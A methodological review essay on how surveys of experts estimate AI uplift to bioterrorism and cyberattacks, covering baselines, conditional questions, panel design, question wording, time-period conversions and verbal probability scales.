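# Survey design and framing effects in eliciting expert views on AI-enabled weapons uplift

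## What surveys of AI uplift ask, and how the main ones were run

Surveys of AI uplift ask specialists in biosecurity, virology and cybersecurity how much AI helps people who want to cause harm. Uplift is the change that access to AI makes to an attacker's chance of success or to the resulting harm. Several research groups ran such surveys in 2025 and 2026, mostly to help AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs and governments judge how much risk is acceptable.

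Members of one panel, asked for the chance of the same kind of disease outbreak in the same year, gave figures more than a hundred times apart. Some of this spread is presumably real disagreement about a subject with little data, and some may come from the questionnaire. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked, when its substance stays the same. Such effects can be large in questions about rare catastrophes, because respondents have few facts to rely on.

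### Why researchers ask experts at all

Large attacks, especially bioterrorist ones, are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that specialists in terrorism risk have called expert judgement the main source for reducing uncertainty, because the data are so sparse. Surveys of such judgements predate language models. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Researchers call the formal version expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop write-up, defines it as a set of methods for extracting and combining expert judgements to get probabilities and a measure of uncertainty.

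*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity, which has decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, with biology, where a panel has to reason about attacks that have never occurred. The contrast is weaker for the biggest events. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malicious programs that spread by themselves and damage data. Of the 17 major worm attacks they list between 1998 and 2023, four damaged data and only two happened after 2008. Records of past attacks also can't show what people will do with an AI system that does not exist yet.

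Developers do measure what their models can do, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. But harm also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want, how they manage the steps that the benchmark leaves out, and how well the target defends itself. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call capabilities "only indicators of risk". Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, criticize companies' practice of switching on safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold, because it doesn't measure the risk and so can't show how much the safeguards reduce it.

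Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and chose at random which of them could use language models as well as the internet. The trial measured how many people in each group completed a set of tasks. How much that matters for the chance of an epidemic depends on things outside the laboratory, which even a well-run experiment does not measure. Parry, Williams and colleagues ran a survey alongside the trial to get a judgement on how much it matters, which they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

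Someone has to translate benchmark scores into estimates of harm, because some rules set their thresholds in terms of harm. Halstead and Righetti give two examples: California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses $1 billion of economic harm, and OpenAI's safety framework tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion.

It is less clear whether a panel can do the conversion well. A number tends to look more certain than the guess behind it, and Halstead and Righetti concede that readers may give it too much weight. They reply that verbal judgements are also open to bias, and make it harder to see where people disagree. Murray and colleagues defend their cyber estimates on similar grounds, but advise against using the exact figures for decisions. This modest defence seems about right, because surveys of this size are better for finding disagreements than for establishing a level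 of risk.

### Uplift, baseline and conditional estimates

The word "uplift" has two meanings in this research. In laboratory studies it usually means a gain in skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, uses it for AI raising a person to a higher level of knowledge or ability. In risk models it means a change in the probability or size of harm, which need not rise in proportion to skill. In Righetti's model of a lone attacker who starts an epidemic, a set of future AI capabilities raises the number of people able to make a known virus about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because biology PhDs account for most of the baseline risk in the model and AI only doubles their success rate.

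Uplift can also be measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two can rank the same results differently. In the study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, cybersecurity experts put a criminal group's chance of successfully creating malware at 25% without AI, and at 30% to 35% with the models available at the time. That is an increase of at most ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.4. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found that the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% given certain AI capabilities. That is an increase of only 1.2 percentage points, but a factor of five.

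Each of these figures needs a baseline, the estimate for the world without the AI capability in question. Studies put it in different places:

- Murray, Quarks and colleagues imagine a world in which attackers have no AI, or get negligible benefit from it.
- Halstead and Righetti assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline includes the systems that attackers already had.
- *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing models, compares with what people can achieve using other public tools, such as ordinary internet search.

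Two panels could agree on every fact about a new model and still report different uplift if one compared the model with no AI and the other with last year's AI.

A conditional estimate is an estimate made on the assumption that something stated, such as a benchmark result, is true. The 1.5% in the study by Williams and colleagues is one. It assumes that AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and carries no view on how likely that is. The 0.3% is different again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the same study, labels the comparison figure "unconditionally", so it already contains whatever AI progress each respondent expected. With E for the epidemic and C for the capability, the relation is:

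P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × (1 − P(C))

A respondent might answer 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% given C, and think C has a 10% chance of arriving in time. The equation puts this person's estimate for the world without C at about 0.17%. The uplift implied by these answers is ninefold, but dividing the published conditional figure by the unconditional one would give fivefold. The discrepancy is small in this survey because most respondents expected the capability only after 2030, but it grows as people come to think the capability is near.

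### Panels, rounds and summary figures

The panel is the set of people whose estimates a study collects. Most panels in this field combine domain experts with superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Studies include generalists partly because domain experts are scarce. People who know both the risk domain and AI are even scarcer, according to participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The write-up treats it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

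Some studies ask their panel once. Others use the Delphi method, in which respondents give estimates over repeated rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers, usually without names, and may revise their own. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Respondents read the material and answer alone, look at one another's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and answer alone again. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. The organisers do not ask for consensus, and they combine the final estimates mathematically.

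Researchers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of them. An average would be a poor choice for very small probabilities. If 76 people answer 0.1% and one answers 50%, the average is about 0.75%, a figure nobody on the panel believes, while the median is still 0.1%.

### Disagreement, doubt and changes of mind

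"The experts are uncertain" can mean that they disagree with each other, that each of them is unsure, or that their views have changed since the last survey. Summaries can easily conflate these three things, and a choice in survey design can affect one without affecting the others.

Spread is how far apart respondents' answers to one question are. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The lower limit is one-sixtieth of the median and the upper limit is only about three times the median, so people disagreed mainly about how close to zero the risk is.

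These are levels of risk, and respondents who disagree about the level may still agree about uplift. Two respondents whose estimates of the chance of an outbreak differ by a factor of 200 can both think that some AI capability would double that chance.

Within-person uncertainty is the width of the range that one respondent gives around a best guess. It would exist even if all respondents gave the same best guess. Righetti asked eleven respondents for their 5th and 95th percentiles, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. For the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker, before any AI uplift, the median low value was 0.01% and the median high value was 1%, so a typical respondent's range spanned a factor of about 100.

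Righetti remarks that these ranges were much wider than the differences between the experts, the superforecasters and the author. Individuals can still disagree widely when their groups' medians are close, and on several questions some individuals' ranges did not overlap at all. At most one of two non-overlapping 90% ranges can contain the true value, so in those cases somebody was surer than the disagreement warranted.

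For each of nine cybersecurity experts, Murray, Quarks and colleagues correlated the width of the expert's ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group average. An expert who gives wider ranges whenever the rest of the group disagrees would score near 1. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The sample is small and the group average may itself be wrong, but for some of these experts a narrow range evidently didn't mean that their best guess was close to the group average.

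A shift in the whole group's view is measured by the change in its median between two surveys. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues asked 65 of the 77 respondents the outbreak question again, after they had learned the results of the laboratory trial. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. This drop of a third is small compared with the 200-fold spread in estimates. The interquartile range also narrowed substantially, which is a separate finding because a group's median and its level of agreement can change independently.

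In the worm survey by Halstead and Righetti, eight experts took part in the first wave and four in the second, and the question covered a period of three months in the first wave and twelve in the second. The expert median could therefore have moved because the respondents or the question changed, even if no one changed their mind.

### Six designs side by side

Most of the evidence comes from six surveys run by three organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the two largest, both on biology. It also helped the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, with its two surveys. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, ran the other two, which tie cyber risk to benchmark tasks.

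| Study | Date | Panel | Quantity asked | What respondents saw first | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute | Published July 2025 | 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 22 superforecasters | Chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths; the same under thirteen AI capability scenarios and with safeguards | None of the authors' estimates or reasoning | Not given in the institute's summary |
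| Parry and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, with the Active Site trial | First survey after August 2025, second three months later | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists; 65 of the 77 answered again | Results of the trial; chance in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Before the second survey: the trial results and one another's forecasts | Two |
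| Righetti, GovAI | March–April 2025 | 6 experts, 5 superforecasters | Parts of a model of a lone attacker; yearly chance of an epidemic and expected deaths, with and without AI capabilities | A draft of the author's model and reasoning | One, then a chance to revise after a shared summary |
| Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, SaferAI malware pilot | Published March 2025 | 7 full respondents, 2 of them later excluded | Chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating malware, given the hardest task its AI can solve | A 25% baseline; five benchmark tasks, from easy to hard | Two for each task, with discussion between |
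| Murray, Quarks and colleagues, SaferAI ransomware Delphi | Published December 2025 | 9 cybersecurity experts | Number of attackers, attempts, success at attack steps and damage, at five levels of AI capability | Baseline values; all the benchmark tasks together | Two, with an online workshop between |
| Halstead and Righetti, GovAI worm pilot | July–August 2025; December 2025–January 2026 | 13 superforecasters and 8 experts, then 13 and 4 | Attackers' capability and willingness; chance of a worm doing over $10 billion of damage; expected damage | A 16-page draft without the authors' estimates | Two waves, no discussion |

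The surveys varied widely in how much thought they asked of experts. In the malware pilot, each task took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read the material and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Righetti advised respondents to spend about five hours. The ransomware study asked each expert for up to 50 estimates per round, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a confidence level and a reason. Murray and colleagues say the full process takes weeks or months, and they left out some questions to shorten it.

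The estimates are becoming outdated. Halstead and Righetti note that AI models became dramatically better at turning software flaws into working attacks in 2026, after their panel had answered. Newer surveys also use different designs. In May and June 2026, a panel answered questions about AI-driven disasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and many of the questions were conditional on set scenarios of AI progress.

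Comparing the studies' headline figures does not isolate the effect of any one design choice, because the studies differ in several ways. In two of the biology studies, Righetti's respondents put the baseline risk at a median of 0.1% a year, and the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put it at 0.3%. Righetti asked only about epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, while Williams and colleagues asked about human-caused epidemics in general. Righetti's respondents had also read the author's reasoning, which may have served as an anchor, a number seen before answering that pulls the answer towards it. They also worked through a model and saw what their own inputs implied before giving a final figure. Any of these differences could explain the gap, or they could partly cancel out and hide a larger one.

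Matching figures are also hard to interpret. The panel of Parry and colleagues also arrived at 0.3%, but for a somewhat broader event and with a different mix of people. The match may reflect a stable opinion, or the effects of those two differences may cancel out. The panels are also not all independent. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended Righetti's five superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in the study by Williams and colleagues.

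Both SaferAI studies map benchmark tasks to attackers' success, so they seem more alike. But one asked about a single step of an attack and the other about a whole chain, including quantities such as the number of attackers, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One showed the tasks in order of difficulty and the other showed them all together. They also differed in their panels, benchmarks and time allowed.

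Any two of the six studies differ in more than one respect, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a single design choice. Isolating it requires a split-ballot experiment, a survey that randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. In Righetti's study, this would have meant giving half of the respondents the draft and the other half a neutral briefing, then asking both groups the same questions.

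## Wording the question: event, attacker, defences and time period

Two respondents can agree on all the facts and still give different numbers if they have different events in mind. A question about the risk of an attack has to specify how much harm counts, whether accidents count, who the attackers are, what defences they face and how long they have. If the question is about AI, it also has to specify how reliably the AI performs. Respondents fill any gap with their own assumptions. Unless they write these down, the researchers see only a wider spread of answers and may mistake it for disagreement about the risk.

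### Harm, cause and attacker

Righetti counts an outbreak of a transmissible disease as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu meet this definition, but the 2001 anthrax attacks do not. Williams and colleagues set the threshold at 100,000 deaths. Parry and colleagues accept either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage, so an outbreak that killed 20,000 people but shut factories and borders for months could count in their survey but not in that of Williams and colleagues.

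No standard correction converts an estimate for one death threshold into an estimate for another, because the difference depends on how large the respondent expects epidemics to be. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic caused by an attack is 100,000 to 10 million. If that range describes individual epidemics, about 95% of those with more than 10,000 deaths also pass 100,000, so raising the threshold from 10,000 to 100,000 would lower Righetti's yearly estimate only from 0.15% to about 0.14%. A respondent who expects health authorities to contain nine out of ten epidemics that pass 10,000 deaths before they reach 100,000 would lower the estimate tenfold.

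Including accidental epidemics with deliberate ones, as Parry and colleagues do, affects the reported uplift as well as the level of risk. Suppose a respondent puts the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic at 0.1% and the risk of one from a laboratory accident at 0.2%, and thinks that some AI capability would triple the first and not change the second. This person would report a threefold uplift if asked about deliberate epidemics, but only a 1.7-fold uplift, from 0.3% to 0.5%, if asked about all human-caused epidemics.

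A question that includes accidents also needs a rule for recognising one. Righetti lists the 1977 Russian flu as only "potentially" an accidental release. If respondents expect the origin of the next outbreak to stay disputed, they can't know whether to count it unless the question specifies who decides whether it was an accident.

Righetti defines a "lone wolf" as an individual or a group of up to five people who want to cause harm and don't take orders from a terrorist organisation or a state, though they may share its ideology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo falls outside this definition because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The limit of five is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives every respondent the same definition. The term "human-caused" on its own is much broader, covering everyone from a student working alone to a government programme.

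Researchers can also ask about different kinds of attackers separately, to see which ones a forecaster is worried about. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters, participants gave separate predictions for state and non-state use of biological weapons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the sum of the two. The sum overstates the chance of at least one such attack, since both kinds could happen in the same period, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

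### Two biological headlines

Two of the best-known figures in this field, the 0.3% a year from Williams and colleagues and Righetti's 0.15%, answer questions that are defined differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that Righetti is half as worried. The later survey by Parry and colleagues uses different definitions from both.

| | Williams and colleagues | Parry and colleagues | Righetti |
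|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years |
| Cause | "Human-caused" | Accidental or deliberate | Deliberate |
| Attackers | Anyone | Anyone | Individuals and groups of up to five |
| Period | 2028 | 2028 | One year, without further AI progress |
| Whose estimate | Median expert | Median of the whole panel | The author |
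| Yearly risk | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Righetti's question and the one from Williams and colleagues each include some events that the other excludes. Only Righetti's question includes an epidemic caused by a lone attacker that kills 50,000 people, and only the one from Williams and colleagues includes a state attack that kills a million.

One person could hold both estimates without contradiction. If lone attackers have a 0.15% chance a year of causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, they account for at most half of the 0.3%, and for less if some of their epidemics stay below 100,000 deaths. States, larger groups and possibly accidents would account for the rest. The two estimates don't show whether that division is believable, so it would be a good question for a panel. Righetti suggests reading the estimates for lone attackers as a lower bound on the total biological risk from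 AI systems that reach a given capability.

It is unclear how far accidents contribute to the 0.3% in the 2025 survey. The abstract by Williams and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary both use the phrase "human-caused epidemic" without defining it. The institute ran both surveys and used the same phrase, which suggests that accidents counted in 2025 as they did in 2026. But the summary introduces the study as being about how language models might enable bioweapon use, which points towards deliberate attacks.

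### Defences, reliability and misreadings

Williams and colleagues asked their panel to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert then put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the scenario added protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal duty on makers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. If a question about 2028 doesn't specify whether such safeguards exist, two experts who accept both figures can still give answers a factor of three apart. Righetti avoids this ambiguity by stating that the AI scenarios assume no additional mitigations.

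Another question in the 2025 survey, on whether a virus design capable of causing an epidemic already exists, left the defences unclear. A design counted if each infected person would, on average, infect more than one other. Righetti reports that many respondents seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures, although they were meant to. Some who answered above 95% cited past pandemic strains such as COVID-19 as proof, but those strains would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today. The answers fell into two clusters, and Righetti gave them little weight. Real disagreement may explain most of the gap between the clusters, but the unclear wording makes it impossible to tell how much.

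Murray and colleagues had a similar problem in their malware pilot. They told participants to assume that the attackers could use the AI model and had already completed the earlier steps of the attack. Participants still wanted to know how strong the target's defences were, how good the average criminal group was at using language models and how long the group had to succeed.

The last of these questions is partly about the attackers' character. For lone bioterrorists, Righetti assumes that 32% of those willing to work for one month would continue for three months and only 8% for a year, so a respondent who pictures a year of work is thinking of an unusual attacker.

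The word "can" was also ambiguous in the question, which specified the hardest task that the model can solve. Murray and colleagues describe their method in terms of the hardest task that a model could "reliably" solve, but they left "reliably" out of the question. They acknowledge that an expert could take "can" to mean solving the task once or consistently, and at the first attempt or after several. They noticed that participants were working from slightly different assumptions.

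The number of attempts an attacker gets can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of five. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For an attacker who can keep trying in private, this model is nearly as useful as a reliable one. If the first failure would alert the target, the attacker has only a 20% chance. So an expert can't interpret "can solve" without knowing the time available and the defences.

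The researchers excluded two experts from the pilot because they had misinterpreted the question, which conversations after the workshop confirmed. Dropping their answers was reasonable, but this method only removes misreadings that somebody notices. Extreme answers are easy to notice. For the easiest task, one expert first estimated 75%, when everyone else's estimates were between 25% and 35%, and lowered it to 30% after discussion. A misreading that produces an ordinary number stays in the data. Researchers could catch more misreadings by asking respondents beforehand which of several example events would count.

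Murray and colleagues conclude that risk scenarios need much more detailed specifications. This is probably right for a question about one step of an attack, but each extra condition narrows the event. An estimate for one type of criminal group attacking one type of company, with stated defences and a fixed deadline, covers only a small part of the risk from AI-assisted crime. A researcher who needs to estimate the total risk has to ask many narrow questions, or ask one broad question and have respondents state their assumptions.

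### Converting time periods, and the Lugar survey

Studies report risks per year, over five years, by 2050 or for a single future year. To compare them, researchers usually assume that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. If p is the yearly probability, the probability of at least one event in T years is:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A risk of 0.3% a year becomes 2.96% over ten years, so simply multiplying by ten works well enough. It works badly for larger probabilities, and for those researchers need the formula in reverse:

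p = 1 − (1 − P(T))^(1/T)

The 50% chance of an attack within five years that Righetti cites comes from a 2005 survey of national security specialists by the US senator Richard Lugar, published as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. If the risk is constant, this is about 12.9% a year, rather than the 10% given by dividing by five.

Respondents estimated the risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks separately, over five and ten years. The nuclear question was about an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. Lugar's report combined the estimates into a risk "as high as" 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten, so no respondent gave the 50% figure as an answer. A constant yearly risk that gives 50% over five years gives 75% over ten, so the combined figures are only roughly consistent with a constant risk. The combined risk also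 depends on how correlated the four risks are, because if terrorists can obtain one of these weapons, they may also be able to obtain others.

A yearly risk of 12.9% is 43 times the 0.3% from Williams and colleagues, but the comparison gives almost no indication of whether experts became less worried after 2005, because the Lugar figure covers four types of weapon and, as usually quoted, has no minimum number of deaths. In the five years after the survey, insurgents in Iraq exploded trucks carrying chlorine, and the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko died of polonium poisoning in London. Whether the forecast came true depends on whether events like these are the kind of attack respondents had in mind.

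Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, later used the survey as a case study in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, drawing lessons for the design of new surveys of this kind. In an appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) review publications that refer to the survey and classify them by their stance on it. For example, they class Edieal Pinker's 2005 paper on terror warnings as questioning the survey.

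In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras compares the survey with the Doomsday Clock and with analysts' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and finds that they differ widely. In a chapter on method, Booker distinguishes opinions collected ad hoc from formal elicitation, which requires careful planning of the questions, response format, choice of experts, setting and analysis. For a combined risk, such planning would include asking respondents to estimate it directly, so that researchers could compare the answers with the figure they calculate from the parts.

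Assuming a constant yearly risk becomes less accurate over longer periods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts long-range forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the population into yearly risks. The biosecurity experts gave 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. These imply a yearly risk of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% for the rest of the century. Spreading the 10.25% evenly over the whole period gives about 0.14% a year, which differs from all three rates. With only 14 experts, the exact pattern is unreliable, and some of it may arise because people find it hard to keep answers for different dates consistent.

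Williams and colleagues and Parry and colleagues both asked only about 2028. Turning their 0.3% into 3% over a decade assumes 2028 is a typical year, but a respondent who expects AI to keep making attacks easier would presumably give more than 3% for the decade. A question about one year also needs a rule for outbreaks that span two years, such as one that starts in November 2028 and reaches 100,000 deaths the following spring.

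### When a predicted share becomes a probability

A dispute in November 2025 showed that researchers can lose track of what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute had published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly about AI progress. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at that time as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the averages of these predictions as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

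*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two people who expect 30% of the panel to choose "slow" will both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

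The two quantities are related, but only through the respondent's opinion of the panel. Let R be rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if R happened, and b the share who would choose it if R did not happen. Then:

expected share = P(R) × a + (1 − P(R)) × b

Suppose a panellist gives R a 20% chance and expects a to be 80% and b to be 10%. The expected share is then 24%, but the single most likely share is 10%, because R probably won't happen. A panellist who skims the question might answer 20%. The same beliefs can therefore lead to three answers, each defensible or at least understandable. The expected share equals P(R) for every value of P(R) only if the respondent expects the whole panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody to see it when it doesn't.

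One of the report's co-authors replied that the design was deliberate, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast objectively. Counting the panel's votes instead lets the institute reward accurate predictions. This method, called intersubjective resolution, relies on a crowd's judgement being better than that of most individuals. The co-author still thought it legitimate to present the results as probabilities that reality would "best match" a scenario, but agreed to add those words and explain the method.

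The critic also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. The author replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress, and added that some people believed the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents who disagree about what AI can do now will interpret any description of future progress differently.

By 2 December the institute had reworded the report, which now gives 23% as the average expert's prediction of the share of panellists who will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The critic was right that a share is different from a probability. The defence is a good reason for asking about votes, but it does not turn the answers into probabilities, and it is still unclear from the new wording which question each panellist had in mind. If the institute had asked panellists first for their own probability and then for the predicted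 vote, it would have had both their opinion and a forecast it could score.

Surveys of uplift can produce the same confusion. Parry and colleagues asked what percentage of novices would complete a set of laboratory tasks, and the median forecast for novices with access to language models was 27%. This is a predicted success rate, not the probability that language models help, and a forecaster could be almost certain of that rate or very unsure.

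### Words for probabilities

Official threat assessments often express likelihood in words. Righetti quotes the terrorism scholar Edwin Bakker's complaint that much of that literature consists of "rather vague and imprecise predictions". Governments have tried to fix this by assigning numerical ranges to certain words. On the British intelligence community's probability yardstick, "realistic possibility" means at least 40% but less than 50%, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, and "remote chance" means 5% or less. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, so an American analyst can use "unlikely" for a risk that a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility".

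Many readers don't know these definitions. In everyday English, someone might well call a 5% chance of an epidemic a realistic possibility, because 5% is high for something so bad. An official who uses the phrase in its British technical sense means a chance of at least 40%.

People who write assessments together can also misunderstand each other. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

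Publishing a scale does little to help. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American terms on 924 people in an online experiment. Without guidance, 32% of interpretations on average agreed with the official meaning. Neither a table of definitions that readers could open in a separate window nor definitions that appeared when they moved the mouse over a term made a substantial difference. Putting the numbers in brackets after each term raised agreement to 66%.

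Such scales would be too coarse for surveys of AI uplift even if everyone understood them. "Remote chance" covers everything up to 5%, so it would describe both the 0.3% and the 1.5% from the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding a fivefold increase. Respondents have to answer in numbers for an increase like this to be visible, although asking for percentages rather than odds can change their answers.

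## Asking for the effect of AI: conditional questions and attack steps

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the survey by Williams and colleagues is both fivefold and 1.2 percentage points. If P₀ is the baseline estimate and P₁ the estimate with the AI capability, the two measures of uplift are:

difference = P₁ − P₀

ratio = P₁ / P₀

Readers can't work out the starting and final risks from a ratio or a difference alone. A "fivefold" increase could be from 0.3% to 1.5% or from 10% to 50%, and an increase of "1.2 percentage points" could be from 0.3% to 1.5% or from 50% to 51.2%.

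How much a safeguard is worth depends on the difference between expected harm with and without AI. In Righetti's scenario, AI coaches lone attackers through laboratory work and planning, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion. A company can compare that sum with a threshold in its safety policy, but it can't use a ratio such as "sevenfold" without knowing the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes common thresholds based on expected harm, defines AI-enabled harm as a difference, summed over all the ways of attacking.

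Ratios are better for comparing kinds of attack whose baselines are far apart. In SaferAI's ransomware study, Murray and colleagues divide an attack's chance of success with AI by its chance without AI and call the result "efficacy uplift". But a ratio needs a baseline above zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, which they assume doesn't currently happen. If AI made such attacks possible, the ratio would be infinite, however rare they were.

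The ratio and the difference can also show opposite trends. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of its LEAP panel, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. The ratio falls from 12.5 for 2030 to 5 for both later dates, while the difference grows from 0.92 percentage points for 2030 to 8 for 2100. The institute's headline of a "roughly 5x increase" is therefore right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030.

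Researchers can avoid choosing between the two by asking for both levels and publishing them. They should also calculate uplift for each respondent before taking a median, because medians of separate questions can be inconsistent with each other. Righetti's six experts gave a median yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.2% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them, a threefold increase. Their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If AI made epidemics more frequent and no less deadly, expected deaths should have at least tripled. Each expert's answers may still be consistent, because the median for each question can come from a different expert.

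### Learning that AI can do something, or supposing it

Respondents can read the words "if AI matches a top team of virologists" in two ways. They can imagine learning that it has happened, which would also tell them about AI in general, because a model that good at virology has probably improved at planning, coding and much else. Or they can imagine that this one capability appears while everything else stays as expected, which is the only reading that isolates the effect of the capability.

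The gap between the two can be large. Take a respondent who thinks that the yearly risk of an epidemic depends on the capability and on whether general AI progress is fast:

| | Slow general progress | Fast general progress |
|---|---|---|
| Without the capability | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| With the capability | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The capability doubles the risk in both columns. Suppose this person gives fast progress a 20% chance. If only the capability changes, the 20% stays the same and the risk rises from 0.32% to 0.64%, a twofold increase. But learning that AI has the capability might raise the person's estimate for fast progress to 70%, and learning that AI lacks it might lower the estimate to 7.5%. With E for the epidemic, C for the capability and F for fast progress, the answer is then:

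P(E | C) = P(E | C, F) × P(F | C) + P(E | C, not F) × P(not F | C)

This gives 0.7 × 1.6% + 0.3 × 0.4% = 1.24% with the capability. The same calculation without it gives about 0.25%, so the increase is now fivefold. An expert could honestly report either figure without changing their beliefs.

Righetti tried to limit what respondents would infer. The condition for the laboratory part of the scenario describes a trial in which the comparison group has AI roughly as good as the best models of 2023. The model under test is better than those but shows no "extreme changes in AI self-improvement capabilities", such as the ability to replace a top machine-learning engineer. This wording excludes the most dramatic futures, though a respondent could still conclude that AI had become much more useful to attackers in other ways.

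SaferAI takes the opposite approach and wants experts to look beyond the benchmark. Murray and colleagues call benchmark scores "key risk indicators", meaning indirect evidence for risk. Neither of their two benchmarks directly tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they assume that scores on other hacking tasks are some indication of it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, likewise note that one benchmark might indicate several capabilities. Estimates obtained this way cover everything that AI systems with a certain score can probably do, including what the benchmark doesn't test.

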